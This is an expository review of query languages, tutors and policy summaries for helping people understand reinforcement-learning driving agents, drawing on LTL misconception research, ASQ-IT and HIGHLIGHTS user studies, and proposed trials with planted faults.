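Matching clips can reveal that a query is too loose but not that it is too tight, and the mistakes in the LTL studies produce both kinds of error. The examples below are invented and apply to whole runs:

| The user wants runs in which | She writes | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The car brakes only when another car is ahead | braking → behind | Too loose: it also returns runs with braking on an empty road after moment 1 |
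| The car brakes at some point | braking | Too tight: it misses runs in which the car starts braking after moment 1 |
| The car stays behind another unless it moves to lane 2 | behind U lane-2 | Too tight: it misses runs in which the car never changes lanes |
| The car stays behind another until it reaches lane 2 and has a clear road | behind U lane-2 | Too loose: it also returns runs in which lane 2 has a car ahead |
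| The car brakes and then moves to lane 2 | F(braking ∧ lane-2) | Both: it returns runs with braking in lane 2 and can miss runs with braking just before the lane change |

The third and fourth users write the same formula, but only one of them will get unwanted runs, which could alert her to the mistake.

ASQ-IT's users cannot make most of these mistakes, because the menus supply the temporal operators. They can still leave out the condition on the middle of a clip, as participants in the comprehension test tended to do when reading, and their query will then be too loose. If they mix up "behind" and "in front of", they will also get clips that contradict their expectations. Watching the clips may help users correct these two errors, which the multiple-choice test counted as failures.

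Whether a user can catch a mistake in a query depends on which clips she watches. In the debugging study, ASQ-IT initially displayed up to four matching clips, chosen at random, so a user who stopped there could easily miss an occasional wrong one. To look for missing clips, she could clear one menu at a time and see what else appeared. Even then, ASQ-IT would leave out matches that exceeded its length limit.

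The visible and silent errors are reversed when the formula is a rule and the program lists the runs that break it. A rule that is too strict produces false alarms, which the user can inspect, but one that is too loose leaves bad runs off the list. The nurse's faulty rule, F recommend → F check, was too loose.

### Experts make these mistakes too

The first LTL study began after two of its authors attended a research talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although some of the audience knew the logic.

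One of the errors that the researchers went on to find looks harmless even to specialists. Asked for a formula meaning that a red light is on exactly once, a researcher in the 2022 study wrote the equivalent of F(red ∧ XG ¬red), and three other answers from researchers suggested a similar misunderstanding of "eventually". In the later study, Greenman and colleagues counted fourteen people who made the same mistake, including some of the symposium researchers. For a car that brakes at exactly one moment, the formula becomes F(braking ∧ XG ¬braking). Three short runs show what it does:

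| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Wanted | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | – | braking | – | Yes | Yes |
| Run 2 | braking | braking | – | No | Yes |
| Run 3 | – | – | braking | Yes | No |

The formula rules out braking after the chosen moment but allows it before, so it returns run 2. In LTLf it also misses run 3, because X requires a next moment and the recording has ended. A correct formula is F braking ∧ G(braking → ¬XF braking), which means that the car brakes at some point and, whenever it brakes, never brakes again.

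The ASQ-IT preprint itself contains two mistakes. One is in the template from the pilot studies, which uses "if … then" where the final pattern uses "and". With that template, a search for the frog crossing the river would also return clips that began on the road, whatever happened in them.

The other slip is in an example that explains "always lane 1" with two sequences of three moments:

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Is "always lane 1" true? |
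|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | lane-1 | lane-1 | – | No |
| Sequence 2 | lane-1 | lane-1 | lane-1, behind | Yes |

The preprint swaps these answers, although Amitai and colleagues describe both sequences correctly just above, including the car's departure from lane 1 in the first. They evidently knew what "always" means, so this was probably a writing mistake. It didn't affect the search engine, which would have given the right answer for both sequences.

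## Can scaffolding extend what users are able to ask?

ASQ-IT's menus prevent most mistakes with temporal operators, but they also prevent users from asking for a zigzag, in which the car leaves lane 1, visits lane 4 and comes back. A designer could add this option for everyone, which would make the form longer. Alternatively, each user could start with the short form and get more options as her skill grows, in the hope that she will eventually ask questions she could not have managed on the first day. Amitai and colleagues suggest different menus for experts and lay people, which leaves open whether one person could move from the simpler form to the fuller one.

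### Hiding options and withdrawing help

Wood, Bruner and Ross introduced the term "scaffolding" in 1976 for help that lets a learner complete a task they could not yet manage alone. A teacher can gradually withdraw this help as the learner improves, which educators call fading. Progressive disclosure, a simpler idea from interface design, means showing users a few options at first and revealing others on request.

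Progressive disclosure makes the first screen less daunting, but a user who later opens the advanced menu may understand it no better than she would have on the first day. Fading removes the help, so it tests whether she has learnt to write correct queries without it.

An experiment with an online algebra tutor compared the two ideas. Reddig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Static, Dynamic, or Adaptive?*, studied 110 students at a technical college in the US state of Georgia, where many students combine their course with a job and a family. The tutor was optional, and the researchers randomly assigned each student who used it to one of three versions:

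| Version | What the student saw | Average course grade |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Every step of the problem, all compulsory | 65% |
| Fading | Fewer steps as the software's estimate of the student's mastery rose, such as three-quarters of them at 25% mastery and one-quarter at 75% | 76% |
| On demand | A box for the final answer, with a button that revealed one step at a time | 79% |

The on-demand group's advantage over the full-version group was statistically significant (p = 0.018), while the fading group's narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062). On-demand students also completed about 239 more problems each than full-version students, and Reddig and colleagues attribute roughly 28 per cent of the grade advantage to this extra use. Students made fewer errors per problem with the two shorter versions, but filling in one box leaves fewer chances for error than filling in twenty, so the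 course grade is the better measure.

This is good evidence for a short first screen, at least when people are free to give up. It is weaker evidence about whether users will learn to use a richer query language, because the algebra tutor's button revealed help with a problem that the student already had to solve, whereas a menu in a query interface reveals ways to ask harder questions. A user who opens that menu may need help that she didn't need before.

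### One query in three layers

A driving instructor suspects that the agent swerves across the road and back for no reason. In the first layer, she has only the start and end menus, so she sets both to lane 1. Most of the clips show a car that stays in lane 1.

The second layer adds a menu for a place the car visits on the way, and she chooses lane 4. An earlier version of ASQ-IT had this option, with the formula below. In the third layer, she can open and edit the formula.

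| Layer | What she does | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets the start and end to lane 1 | lane-1 ∧ FG lane-1 |
| 2 | Adds a visit to lane 4 | lane-1 ∧ F(lane-4 ∧ F lane-1) |
| 3 | Opens the formula and repairs it | lane-1 ∧ F(lane-4 ∧ FG lane-1) |

The formula in layer 2 needs repair because it requires the car to return to lane 1 but lets it finish elsewhere. These invented runs show the difference. For brevity, they omit the car's crossings of lanes 2 and 3 on its way to and from lane 4.

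| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | lane-1 | lane-4 | lane-1 | lane-1 | Match | Match | Match |
| Run B | lane-1 | lane-4 | lane-1 | lane-2 | No match | Match | No match |
| Run C | lane-1 | lane-1 | lane-1 | lane-1 | Match | No match | No match |

Run B should make her suspicious. She added a condition, which should have narrowed her results, but the new query accepts a run that the old one rejected. Adding a G to the query restores the ending she asked for in layer 1, because FG constrains the last moment of the run.

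ASQ-IT's search would hide the mistake because it ends a clip at the first moment that completes a match. For both formulas, that is when the car first returns to lane 1, so she would see moments 1 to 3 of run B either way. Apart from any effect of the limits on clip length, the two formulas always return the same clips. Their results differ only when a program tests whole runs, for example to count how many end where they began. She could therefore practise with the faulty formula for weeks and still misunderstand what it means.

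The new menu also causes a problem with an old one. If she wants the car to stay behind another car during the whole zigzag, she might set "behind" to "stays constant". ASQ-IT's formula for this choice includes X(behind U lane-1), which requires the car to stay behind another from the second moment until it is in lane 1. But the car started in lane 1 and is probably still there at the second moment, so the condition is satisfied before the car changes lanes. This hardly mattered when the query didn't require a visit to lane 4, because the search would have ended the clip at that point. Now the designer has to replace that part of the formula with G behind. Even though the search engine can already handle the new query, somebody has to check how each new menu combines with the others.

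If the extra state has the same 5 positions and 5 lanes as the start state, the number of possible queries rises to 30,000 × 25 = 750,000, while the instructor has only ten more menu entries to read. The earlier figure of 900,000 assumed the end state's 6 positions. The third layer removes the limit, but it also lets her make the mistakes that the menus prevented.

### Getting from one layer to the next

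Designers have long controlled when users meet new functions. In the layered interfaces that Shneiderman described in 2003, users begin with a small set of functions and move up to larger sets when they choose. Carroll and Carrithers (1984) instead blocked a program's advanced functions for beginners. A query form could do this by greying out the "visits on the way" menu. The instructor would learn that the question exists before she could ask it, but neither layering nor blocking would teach her what the answer means.

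Editable examples require more work from her. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners* (2026) tested two kinds on 155 undergraduates using a tutor for logic problems. One group fixed mistakes in worked solutions and another filled in missing rules. Both groups did significantly better on a later test than students who received passive examples, although the benefits depended on how much students already knew. The faulty zigzag formula from layer 2 would make a good exercise in fixing mistakes. But the students were solving logic problems on a university course, so the result may not carry over to lay people using a query form.

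The interface could also show the matching part of the formula next to each menu choice. When the instructor set the end to lane 1, "FG lane-1" would appear beside the menu, and when she changed it to lane 2, only the number would change. After enough queries, she might recognise "FG" as the part that fixes the ending. Or she might learn to ignore the formula, since she can use the menus just as well without reading it.

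She will find a formula harder to ignore when it rejects a run she expected to match. In *Computer Says No* (2025), Wickström complains that tools for testing software against temporal formulas usually report only that a test failed, perhaps with a trace, and leave the programmer to work out why. He argues for messages that explain the failure. For run B and the repaired formula, such a message might read, "The car started in lane 1 and visited lane 4, but it finished in lane 2."

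A related method, Rule Status Assessment, uses temporal logic rules to describe an agent's behaviour at individual moments. *Pointwise-in-time diagnostics for reinforcement learning during training and runtime* (2024) adds an interactive version, in which the user picks any moment of a run and automatically gets detailed diagnostics for it. The paper demonstrates this version on an advanced agent, but the demonstration doesn't show whether people write better queries after using it.

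Explanations that point to a single moment suit some temporal operators better than others. If the agent breaks G(braking → behind), the program can point to the first time it braked when it wasn't behind another car. But when a run fails F lane-4, the explanation has to describe the whole run, because the car was never in lane 4.

The same messages could appear beside near misses when a query is too strict. If the instructor sees a run she wanted among them, she can tell from its message which condition to change.

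### A tutor built from common mistakes

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes the LTL Tutor, a free website for practising linear temporal logic (LTL). The tutor supplements a course and isn't meant for complete beginners. Its designers assume that learners know some formal logic and may have heard a lecture or two on LTL.

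Learners either choose the formula that matches an English sentence or decide which traces satisfy a formula. The wrong options come from the misconceptions that Greenman and colleagues had catalogued. One example concerns a locomotive whose headlight must be on, then or later, whenever its engine is on. The correct formula is G(engine → F headlight), and the tutor can turn it into these near misses:

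| Wrong option | Mistake it represents | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| engine → F headlight | Leaving out "always" | Too loose: it ignores an engine that starts after the first moment |
| G(engine → headlight) | Leaving out "eventually" | Too tight: it rejects a headlight that comes on a little late |
| F(engine → headlight) | Confusing "always" with "eventually" | Too loose: a single moment with the engine off is enough |

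Random changes would also produce wrong formulas, such as G(engine ∧ F headlight). But few learners would choose that one, and a teacher could not tell why those few had chosen it.

When a learner answers a question of this kind wrongly, the tutor shows her a trace that demonstrates why her choice was wrong and explains how her formula relates to the correct one. For questions about traces, she can also step through the formula one moment at a time. The tutor estimates which misconceptions she probably has, giving more weight to recent mistakes, and asks more questions that involve them. Once she has got at least five questions wrong, it explains her most likely misconception in general terms.

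By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 530 of them (23.4 per cent) wrong. The most common mistake, behind 29 per cent of the wrong answers, was to read a formula as if it contained an extra "always". The tutor's general explanation, which may be its most useful feature, appears only after a user gets five answers wrong. At most 106 people can have reached that point, so most users never saw the explanation.

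The 2025 paper reports how people used the tutor, but not whether they learnt from it. In a March 2026 talk, Prasad and colleagues examined learning with a statistical model that relates the chance of a correct answer to the number of questions a person has already answered, allowing for differences between students and between formulas. The model can detect improvement on the tutor's own questions, but it can't separate the tutor's effect from that of the course many users were taking. Someone who gets better at picking a formula from a list may also still struggle to write one. Lu and Krishnamurthi (2024) describe a similar tutor for programming languages in *Identifying and Correcting Programming Language Behavior Misconceptions*, and write that it "appears to improve understanding".

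Prasad and colleagues chose not to use a language model to translate the tutor's formulas into English, because a wrong translation would mislead learners. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether explanations written by language models could teach people to choose informative questions. According to the paper's subtitle, these explanations "do not yet suffice". In one task, participants had to find a single blockage in a system of pipes by choosing where to measure the water pressure. The trial compared people who taught themselves with people who received explanations from a model or an expert, and all the groups could see whether their practice answers were right.

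### Making people show their work

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge specifications more accurately when they first have to construct examples. The study followed Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag experiment but used a simpler game, in which a single agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of an opponent. Most of the 55 adult participants were volunteers from the general public, and a few were recruited for their expertise in formal methods. For each of ten specifications, participants decided whether every plan it allowed would win. Random guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

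| Group | What participants did before answering | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing further | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples without feedback | Drew example plans | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples with feedback | Drew example plans, and the software rejected any that broke the specification | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.453), although the groups that drew examples took about twice as long. After the researchers excluded people who had given up, each group had only around 15 left, so the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was very large, about 16 percentage points or more. A smaller benefit is still possible. The study also lasted a single session, whereas Hurley and colleagues note that much of the strong evidence for active learning comes from courses of a semester or more.

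The exercise may have made it harder for participants to answer correctly. They had to draw three winning plans that satisfied a specification to call it valid, or one losing plan that satisfied it to call it invalid. But an invalid specification can allow many winning plans, so finding three is weak evidence that it is valid. When a specification was invalid, participants who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn plans that satisfied it. Understanding what the specification allowed did not lead them to look for a losing plan that would show it was invalid.

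One participant found a better strategy, imagining a "suicidal" robot that was trying to lose. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software find them.

### Choosing between contrasting traces

PICK, described in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026), finds revealing cases automatically. The user writes a request in English, and a language model proposes several formulas. PICK looks for traces that satisfy some of the formulas but not others and shows them in pairs. The user accepts or rejects each trace, or says she is unsure, and PICK counts her answers as votes for or against the formulas. It drops a formula after two votes against it, and selects the last one left if that formula has at least one vote in its favour.

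Given the two zigzag formulas as candidates, PICK could show the instructor runs A and B. Both formulas accept run A, but only the faulty one accepts run B. She would decide whether a car that returns to lane 1 and then moves to lane 2 counts as a zigzag, which she can do without knowing what G means. She would also see the case that ASQ-IT's search hides.

PICK's designers tested it on people with essentially no knowledge of LTL. According to their 2026 talk, the candidate formulas were answers that people had given in the earlier research on misconceptions, and participants saw only traces. They needed a median of 8 classifications to reach a result with three candidates, 10 with seven, and 13 with nine. The paper reports that novices using PICK matched participants trained in the field. This is the most encouraging result so far for people who can't read a formula.

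PICK depends on having the right formula among the candidates. If none fits, the user may reject them all, and PICK then reports a problem, which is safer than accepting the best of a bad set. Users also make mistakes. In early trials on text-matching patterns, a single vote against a candidate eliminated it, and many participants ended up with none. After the designers raised the threshold to two votes, this happened less often.

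PICK widens the range of questions people can get answered, but it never withdraws its help, so success with it doesn't show that they could ask the next question alone. That may not matter to a nurse who checks an agent twice a year, but someone who investigates agents every day would gain more from learning to see the missing case herself.

### A test of lasting growth

Success during practice is a poor guide to what people will remember. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that students practising mathematics should continue until they had mastered an exercise. More students reached three correct answers in a row, but the rule alone did not improve their results on a delayed test. Delayed results looked better when the rule was combined with AI tutoring, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material students had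 already practised.

Researchers could test whether a layered query interface teaches people anything lasting by randomly assigning driving instructors with no training in logic to two groups. One group would start with the short form and unlock further layers over five weekly sessions, while the hints and worked queries gradually disappeared. The control group would get the full interface at once and practise for the same amount of time, so that researchers could tell whether any improvement came from the layers or just from practice.

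Two weeks after the last session, both groups would write queries in the full interface without help. Some tasks would use the familiar driving predicates and others new ones, such as those for Frogger, after a short introduction to the game. The researchers would run each query on a hidden set of complete runs that included near misses like run B. A query would lose marks for accepting unwanted runs and for rejecting wanted ones, so a participant could not score well with a query that only produced a few convincing clips.

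| Possible result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The layered group writes better queries on both sets of tasks | Adding options gradually helped people learn to ask about time |
| It does better only with the driving predicates | People learnt particular menus and queries, not the general idea |
| It did better during practice but not on the final test | The help was doing much of the work |
| The two groups do equally well, but fewer people leave the layered group | The simple start kept people involved without teaching them more |

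About 64 people in each group would give the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The researchers would also have to follow up the people who dropped out, because if the full interface drove away everyone who found it difficult, the results of those who remained could make it appear to teach better.

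## Does asking one's own questions improve understanding of an agent?

A person could learn to write good queries and still understand an agent no better than someone who watched a few well-chosen clips of it. The main alternative to a query language is a policy summary, a set of clips that an algorithm chooses without any question from the user. Because a summary needs almost no training and can show people behaviour they would not have thought to look for, a query language is worth learning only if asking questions teaches them something they would not learn from watching the clips.

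### Letting an algorithm choose the clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing people the moments when an agent's decision matters most. Their method uses the agent's action values, or Q-values. The value Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in state s. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

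Suppose a driving agent estimates these values at three moments:

| Moment | Brake | Change lane | Accelerate | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The road is empty | 9 | 9.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The car ahead brakes hard | 8 | 7 | −20 | 28 | 1 |
| A gap beside a slow car is closing | 4 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

A summary with room for one clip would show the car ahead braking hard. Amir and Amir ran 50 simulated games and kept five moments, each in a clip of 40 states that ended ten states after the important one. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces the old one if the new one is more important. This makes it harder for five nearly identical near-collisions to fill the summary.

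The choice of formula affects what people see. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. In the example, this would select the closing gap instead. Some of the nine actions available to that paper's Pac-Man agents always had low values, so the difference between the best and worst actions would have been a poor guide.

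Amir and Amir tested their summaries on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants watched summaries of two Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for choosing the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the agent's play. In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped further when the two agents were close in skill.

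The opening clips were particularly misleading when the agents differed most. Participants often called the best agent reckless, apparently because it took more risks early on, and expected it to lose. Genuine recordings can therefore give a false impression if they are poorly chosen, whether through a user's queries or by an algorithm.

The best argument for summaries is that newcomers may not know what to ask. A driving instructor would probably search for tailgating and careless lane changes, because her pupils have those faults. She may never think to check whether the agent sometimes swerves towards cars it has just overtaken, but a summary could show her this within a minute.

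However, HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own values, and Amir and Amir warn that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important. If the agent in the example wrongly gave accelerating towards the braking car a value of 9 instead of −20, it would accelerate, and the difference between the values would be only 9 − 7 = 2. The summary would show the closing gap and leave out the crash.

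*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes clips chosen by the largest value gaps as representative of an agent's best performance, and adds other criteria to help people also understand its limitations. But HIGHLIGHTS can show failures. In Amir and Amir's second experiment, the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary of the weakest agent included a scene in which a ghost caught it, and participants often mentioned this when they chose the other agent. A summary of this kind doesn't show how often such failures happen.

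### A driving agent with a hidden trigger

Amitai and colleagues compared ASQ-IT with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV on a task that should favour asking questions: finding out what makes a faulty agent go wrong. Ofra Amir co-wrote the papers on both methods, so the team knew HIGHLIGHTS-DIV well. The participants were 13 graduate students who had taken at least one course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT's menus, and the other five used HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which offered 40 clips in order of importance. Each session took about 45 minutes.

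To create a faulty agent, the researchers combined two policies. A normal policy drove the car until a particular condition became true, and then a second policy took over. For one agent, the second policy favoured the top lane. For the other, it tried to hit other cars, and the trigger was being in lane 2 and "above" another car, as seen on the screen. Participants did three tasks:

| Task | Agent | What participants did |
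|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Switches to favouring the top lane | Used their tool to choose the trigger from four options and described the change in behaviour |
| Hypotheses | Switches to trying to hit other cars | Watched two videos of the fault and suggested possible triggers |
| Verification | The same | Used their tool to test their suggestions and gave one final answer |

In the elimination task, the ASQ-IT users could set the menus to each option in turn and watch what the agent did. All eight reached the right answer, six of them as soon as they queried it. The HIGHLIGHTS users had to wait for the options to appear in the clips. They found this hard and mostly based their answers on the option they had seen most often.

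For the other two tasks, an answer scored 0 if it was unrelated to the trigger, 1 if it was partly right, 2 if it included the exact trigger among several suggestions, and 3 if it gave only the exact trigger. In the verification task, participants could give only one final answer, so nobody could score 2.

| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for hypotheses | 1.0 | 2.0 |
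| Average score for final answer | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Ended with the exact trigger | 4 | 1 |
| Score rose, stayed the same, fell | 4, 4, 0 | 1, 1, 3 |
| Average number of clips watched during verification | 30 | 47 |

The averages moved in opposite directions, in favour of asking, but the groups are so small that this is weak evidence. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a two-sided p of about 0.56 for the difference between four out of eight and one out of five. If the tools were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time.

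The most suggestive result is that three HIGHLIGHTS users' scores fell and no ASQ-IT user's did (p = 0.035 by the same test). However, this is one of several comparisons that could be made after seeing the data. The HIGHLIGHTS group also started with higher scores, which had further to fall, while three ASQ-IT users started at 0 and could not score lower.

Three HIGHLIGHTS users had scored 2 for listing the exact trigger among their suggestions. When they had to choose a final answer, only one picked it, and the other two gave answers that were partly right. If each had tossed a coin between the exact trigger and a partly right alternative, they would have done this badly or worse half the time. The scores therefore suggest that HIGHLIGHTS didn't help these people choose, but don't show that it misled them.

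It is unclear why the groups started so far apart. Everyone watched the same two videos before suggesting triggers, so the difference could be due to chance or to the different tools they used in the elimination task. The HIGHLIGHTS users based their suggestions on examples from that task. Three of the ASQ-IT users suggested new kinds of cause, such as speed or the act of changing lanes. Thinking more broadly could help in an investigation, but here it led them away from the answer. ASQ-IT also had no menu for speed, so they could not test that idea directly.

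### How people tested their ideas

The session recordings give better evidence for the value of queries than the scores do. One ASQ-IT user suspected that the agent lost control either when it was above another car or when it was above one in lane 2. The user first searched for both conditions together and saw the agent start to lose control. The user then dropped the lane condition, but most of the results were still from lane 2, so the user restricted the start and end to other lanes. Finally, the user searched for lane 2 alone and quickly ruled it out. By changing one condition at a time, the user found that the agent lost control only when both were true.

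Another participant first thought, wrongly, that the agent was speeding up to catch the cars in front, but identified the exact trigger after nine queries and 72 clips. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their original ideas, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users.

The HIGHLIGHTS users could not look for evidence against their ideas, and all five mentioned their lack of control over the clips. One of them watched 108 clips during verification. Only 40 were available, so many must have been repeats, and the user complained, "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence".

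One ASQ-IT user became more confident in an answer that was only partly right, despite being able to query the agent's behaviour. Amitai and colleagues attributed this to confirmation bias, which is an easy mistake to make with a search tool. A user who thinks being in lane 2 triggers dangerous driving can search for clips of the agent in lane 2, see some dangerous driving and feel reassured. To test her idea, she also needs to see the agent in lane 2 with no car beside it, but the system won't show her those clips unless she asks for them.

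The conditions of the study also made querying look easier than it might be elsewhere. The paper's first author sat with every participant, encouraged them to think aloud and cleared up misunderstandings. Amitai and colleagues argue that this affected both groups equally, but ASQ-IT has more to misunderstand, so its users probably gained more from having one of its designers in the room. The planted fault also suited the menus, because two menu options together described its trigger. If the agent had gone wrong above a certain speed, no ASQ-IT query could have isolated the cause.

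No lay people took part in this study. The researchers had found it hard to motivate online participants to explore an agent, because they want to finish quickly. The evidence for queries is therefore hard to compare with the evidence for summaries, which have helped ordinary online workers with the fairly simple task of choosing the better of two players. Queries may have helped graduate students with the harder task of finding a fault, but we don't know whether a lay person, such as a driving instructor, would get the same benefit.

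Amitai and colleagues suggest that users start with HIGHLIGHTS and then move on to ASQ-IT. The instructor could notice a strange swerve in the summary and use queries to find out when it happens. They also think a summary may be better for someone who only needs a general impression of the agent.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Whether asking "helps" depends on what the researchers measure. The common measures can disagree, and each can make a tool look better than it is:

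| Measure | What participants do | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rate the tool or its explanations | They may enjoy a tool that teaches them nothing |
| Comprehension | Answer questions about what a query or explanation means | They may understand the query but draw the wrong conclusion from the clips |
| Prediction | Say what the agent will do next | They may be right in common situations and miss rare faults |
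| Fault finding | Say when and how the agent goes wrong | They may succeed only because they knew there was a fault |
| Calibrated confidence | Rate how sure they are of each answer | Someone who knows they are guessing is well calibrated but no wiser |
| Reliance | Decide whether to accept the AI's decision | Accepting everything works well until the AI is wrong |

People can prefer one kind of summary of an agent's behaviour without performing better when they use it. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model read descriptions of 50 runs by an agent and write a summary of its behaviour. The agents in the user study moved around a grid and had to find a key and unlock a door. Of the 192 online participants, 75.5 per cent thought the text was better than a HIGHLIGHTS video for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But when participants had to match a summary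 to one of three agents, the text group did not do significantly better or worse than the video group. For one of the agents, the text group was significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. But the model's input contained only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any reasons in the text were guesses. Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning rated the summaries' accuracy at 0.82 out of 1 on average, with half credit for points that were partly right. None of the experts who judged one summary accepted its statement that the agent "frequently checks for walls".

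People's confidence didn't reliably reflect their accuracy with videos either. In Amir and Amir's first experiment, people comparing the two better-trained players were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident. The researchers suspect that people thought a short summary was enough because they didn't know what it had left out.

The choice of task can reverse which explanation people prefer. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments with online workers, using a simulated AI that judged whether photographed meals were high in fat and was right three-quarters of the time. The AI explained its judgements with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people did a proxy task (a simpler substitute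 for the real one) in which they only had to predict what the AI would decide. In the other, 65 people saw the AI's advice with explanations and made the decision themselves.

| | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred when predicting the AI's decision | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred when making the decision | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

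Researchers who used only the prediction task would have concluded that people prefer photographs. If they had instead asked decision-makers for their preference, they would have recommended the ingredient lists, although those made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people busy making decisions trusted the lists because checking them took more effort.

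In a follow-up, 11 people, mostly graduate students, made the decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photographs, as people had in the prediction task. The researchers think having to talk about the explanations made participants examine them more carefully. The students in the ASQ-IT study also thought aloud, so they may have tested their ideas more thoroughly than they would have alone.

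### More conversation, more over-reliance

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared chats with a dashboard as ways to explore explanations of an AI's advice. Of its 306 participants, 77.5 per cent had no background in machine learning. Each participant decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then after seeing the advice of an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group received only the advice. The others could also explore explanations of it through a dashboard, one of two guided chats in which they mostly chose from set questions, or a free chat with an assistant based on GPT-4. One of the guided chats also steered people towards the features they had relied on in their own first decision.

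| | Advice only | Dashboard | Guided chat | Guided chat based on the user's reasons | Free chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Stayed with a correct answer when the AI disagreed | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

The people with the free chat spent nearly three times as long as those who saw only the advice, but were about as accurate. They were also the most likely to abandon a correct answer when the AI disagreed, keeping it only 11 per cent of the time, significantly less often than people with the dashboard.

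The free chat did not improve understanding either. He and colleagues measured this by comparing the three features each participant considered most important with those that had most influenced the AI. People with the free chat did significantly worse than those with any of the other explanation tools. The statistical tests did not support the hypothesis that conversation improves understanding, although according to the paper's abstract it can. The researchers suggest that both the dashboard and the chats created an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something better than they do.

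These results look very different from those of TalkToModel, whose users found answers faster and more accurately by asking in their own words. But TalkToModel's participants had to look up facts about a model, whereas the loan participants had to decide when to trust one. A nurse who checks an AI agent has to do both, and fluent answers may help less with deciding when to trust it.

The form of the answer may matter more than the freedom to ask. ASQ-IT answers a question with clips that the user has to interpret, whereas the loan assistant gave a finished explanation that people could simply accept. This may explain why ASQ-IT encouraged people to revise their ideas and the loan assistant encouraged them to defer, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. The ASQ-IT study was about a driving agent, the loan study was about single predictions, and their participants had very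 different training.

Evidence from tools for language-model agents doesn't settle the question for non-experts. The engineers who tested *Insights Generator* could check its advice by trying it on the agent, so their success rates don't show whether a non-expert would notice that a report was wrong.

### A trial with planted faults

A better test would give the same agents to people with different tools and measure what they learn. The participants could be driving instructors with no training in logic, programming or machine learning, since they would recognise bad driving without help. The researchers would randomly assign them to five groups, all working from the same recordings:

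| Group | What participants use |
|---|---|
| Menus | ASQ-IT's form |
| Formal language | LTLf formulas that they write themselves, with the same predicates as the menus |
| Ordinary language | Typed questions, which a language model translates into LTLf and shows back to them in plain words |
| Policy summary | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
| Matched viewing | The clips that one member of the menus group retrieved, in the same order, with no control over them |

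Comparison with the matched-viewing group would show whether asking itself helps. People with menus might do well because their queries find informative clips, or because choosing a query makes them think. If the matched viewers learn just as much, the benefit comes from the clips, and a better algorithm for choosing them might remove the need to ask.

Every group would have the same total time, perhaps three hours over two days, including training. The formal-language group would spend much of it learning the notation, but the comparison should include this drawback of the approach. Nobody who helped design the tools would be in the room.

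Each participant would examine four agents:

| Agent | Planted fault | What participants are asked |
|---|---|---|
| A | Drifts towards the next lane after a car passes it, which the menus can describe | Would you let this agent drive? |
| B | None | Would you let this agent drive? |
| C | Tries to hit other cars when it is in lane 3 behind another car, which the menus can describe | This agent sometimes tries to hit other cars. When does it do so? |
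| D | Brakes too late above a certain speed, which the menus cannot describe | This agent sometimes brakes too late. When does it do so? |

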